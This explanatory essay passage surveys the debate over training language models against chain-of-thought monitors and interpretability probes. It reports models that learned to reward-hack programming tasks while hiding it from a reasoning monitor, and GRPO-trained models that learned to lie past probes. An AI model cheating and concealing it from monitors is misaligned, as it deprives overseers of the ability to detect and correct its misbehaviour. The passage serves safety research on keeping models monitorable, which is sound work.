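Some people think developers should not train on a model's internals at all. In 2025, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz called doing so "the most forbidden technique". He argued that developers may train on a model's final output, but never on the process that produced it or on the tools that reveal that process. His reason was that developers need those tools to detect misbehaviour, and training on them teaches the model to defeat them. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts selects partly for aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

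The evidence behind the warning comes mostly from models' written reasoning. In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI showed that a language model could catch another model cheating on programming tasks by reading its reasoning. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) recounts that when they made the monitor's verdict part of training, the monitored model learned to cheat without making it obvious in its reasoning. The result may differ for detectors that read activations, because a model can leave a thought out of its written reasoning more easily than out of the computation that produces its answer.

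A ban would also be hard to keep. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes technical errors that exposed the written reasoning of several Claude models to the training signal. One error went unnoticed for a long time.

Nanda (2026), in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, argued that this research should not be taboo. All training optimises some imperfect proxy for good behaviour, and Nanda saw no fundamental reason to allow proxies based on outputs but forbid those based on internals. Internals may be the best way to specify some goals, such as getting a model to do the right thing for the right reason and not just because it is being watched. He did not know whether developers should use such methods on their most capable models, and he wanted the research done so that they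 could find out.

Nanda also suggested when the training should work, reasoning that gradient descent usually takes the easiest route to a better score. If the model can do well only by evading the probe, the probe has to be extremely robust, but if the model could do just as well by behaving properly, the probe only has to be harder to evade than good behaviour is to learn. The experiments with toxic text and false claims fit this account. In the toxic text experiment, the model could not predict its training data well without learning something the probe penalised. In the false claims experiment, it could satisfy the probe by making good corrections.

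One commenter replied that developers most need a detector they have kept out of training. Developers who train on outputs can still check the written reasoning, and those who train on the reasoning can still check the internals. If they train on the internals and the bad behaviour seems to disappear, they have nothing deeper to check to find out whether it really has. The commenter also expected companies to use any method that seemed to work unless someone had already shown that it hid misbehaviour, which puts the burden of proof in the wrong place.

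Nanda answered that a model's internals offer several sources of evidence, so if training defeats linear probes, non-linear probes or activation oracles might still work. He also questioned how much there was to lose, since he did not yet trust any lie detector and thought it was still unclear whether interpretability was useful for auditing at all.

Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* turns this into a plan. Developers would train with tools that need little compute, such as sparse autoencoders, and test the finished model with tools that need more, such as activation oracles and AI agents that have plenty of time to investigate. The essay acknowledges that the plan is still hypothetical and that the tools may share assumptions about how models represent information, in which case training against one could make the others less reliable. Goodfire has a commercial interest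 in the answer. According to *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, by July 2026 the company had opened a private trial of a platform for training language models and had used it to reproduce the hallucination experiment.

Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, thought Mowshowitz and Yudkowsky were right about today's language models but not about every possible design. He used the example of compassion. People feel bad when they merely believe that a distant friend is suffering, so some part of the brain must be reading their beliefs and turning them into a reward. According to Byrnes, this does not teach people to hide their beliefs from themselves, because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately and updates them differently. The reward changes what people want, while their beliefs keep improving through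 prediction. Training would put no direct pressure on an AI system built this way to disguise the beliefs that the overseer reads.

The idea resembles Hubinger's design with separate parts for knowledge and objectives, and has the same difficulty, since nobody knows how to make a capable language model separate the two. A few days after publishing, Byrnes added a correction, noting that if the system happened to try a form of deception that the detector missed, the reward would encourage it to repeat it, even though nothing had altered its beliefs. Cundy and Gleave's GRPO models appear to have learned to lie in much this way, while their DPO models, which were trained without generating their own responses, mostly did not.

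Nanda considered repeatedly refitting a probe during training more dangerous than using a fixed one. He thought that if a fixed probe failed, developers could probably train another one afterwards. But repeated refitting trains the model against every new probe, and he expected this to eventually produce a model that no probe could read. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, by researchers at ETH Zurich and Tübingen, found instead that refitted probes improved behaviour where fixed ones failed, and that new probes still worked afterwards. The one sign of what Nanda feared was that harmfulness became harder to detect in some of the later layers when the researchers trained a completely new probe after every update instead of adjusting the old one.

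The experiment was too short to settle the matter. Nanda's example was a probe that developers retrain every 100 steps, but the harmlessness runs lasted only 50 steps. The researchers also tested only whether new linear probes could read the trained models. They did not try activation oracles, sparse autoencoders or natural language autoencoders. Developers who had already used probes for training would need to keep tools like these in reserve.
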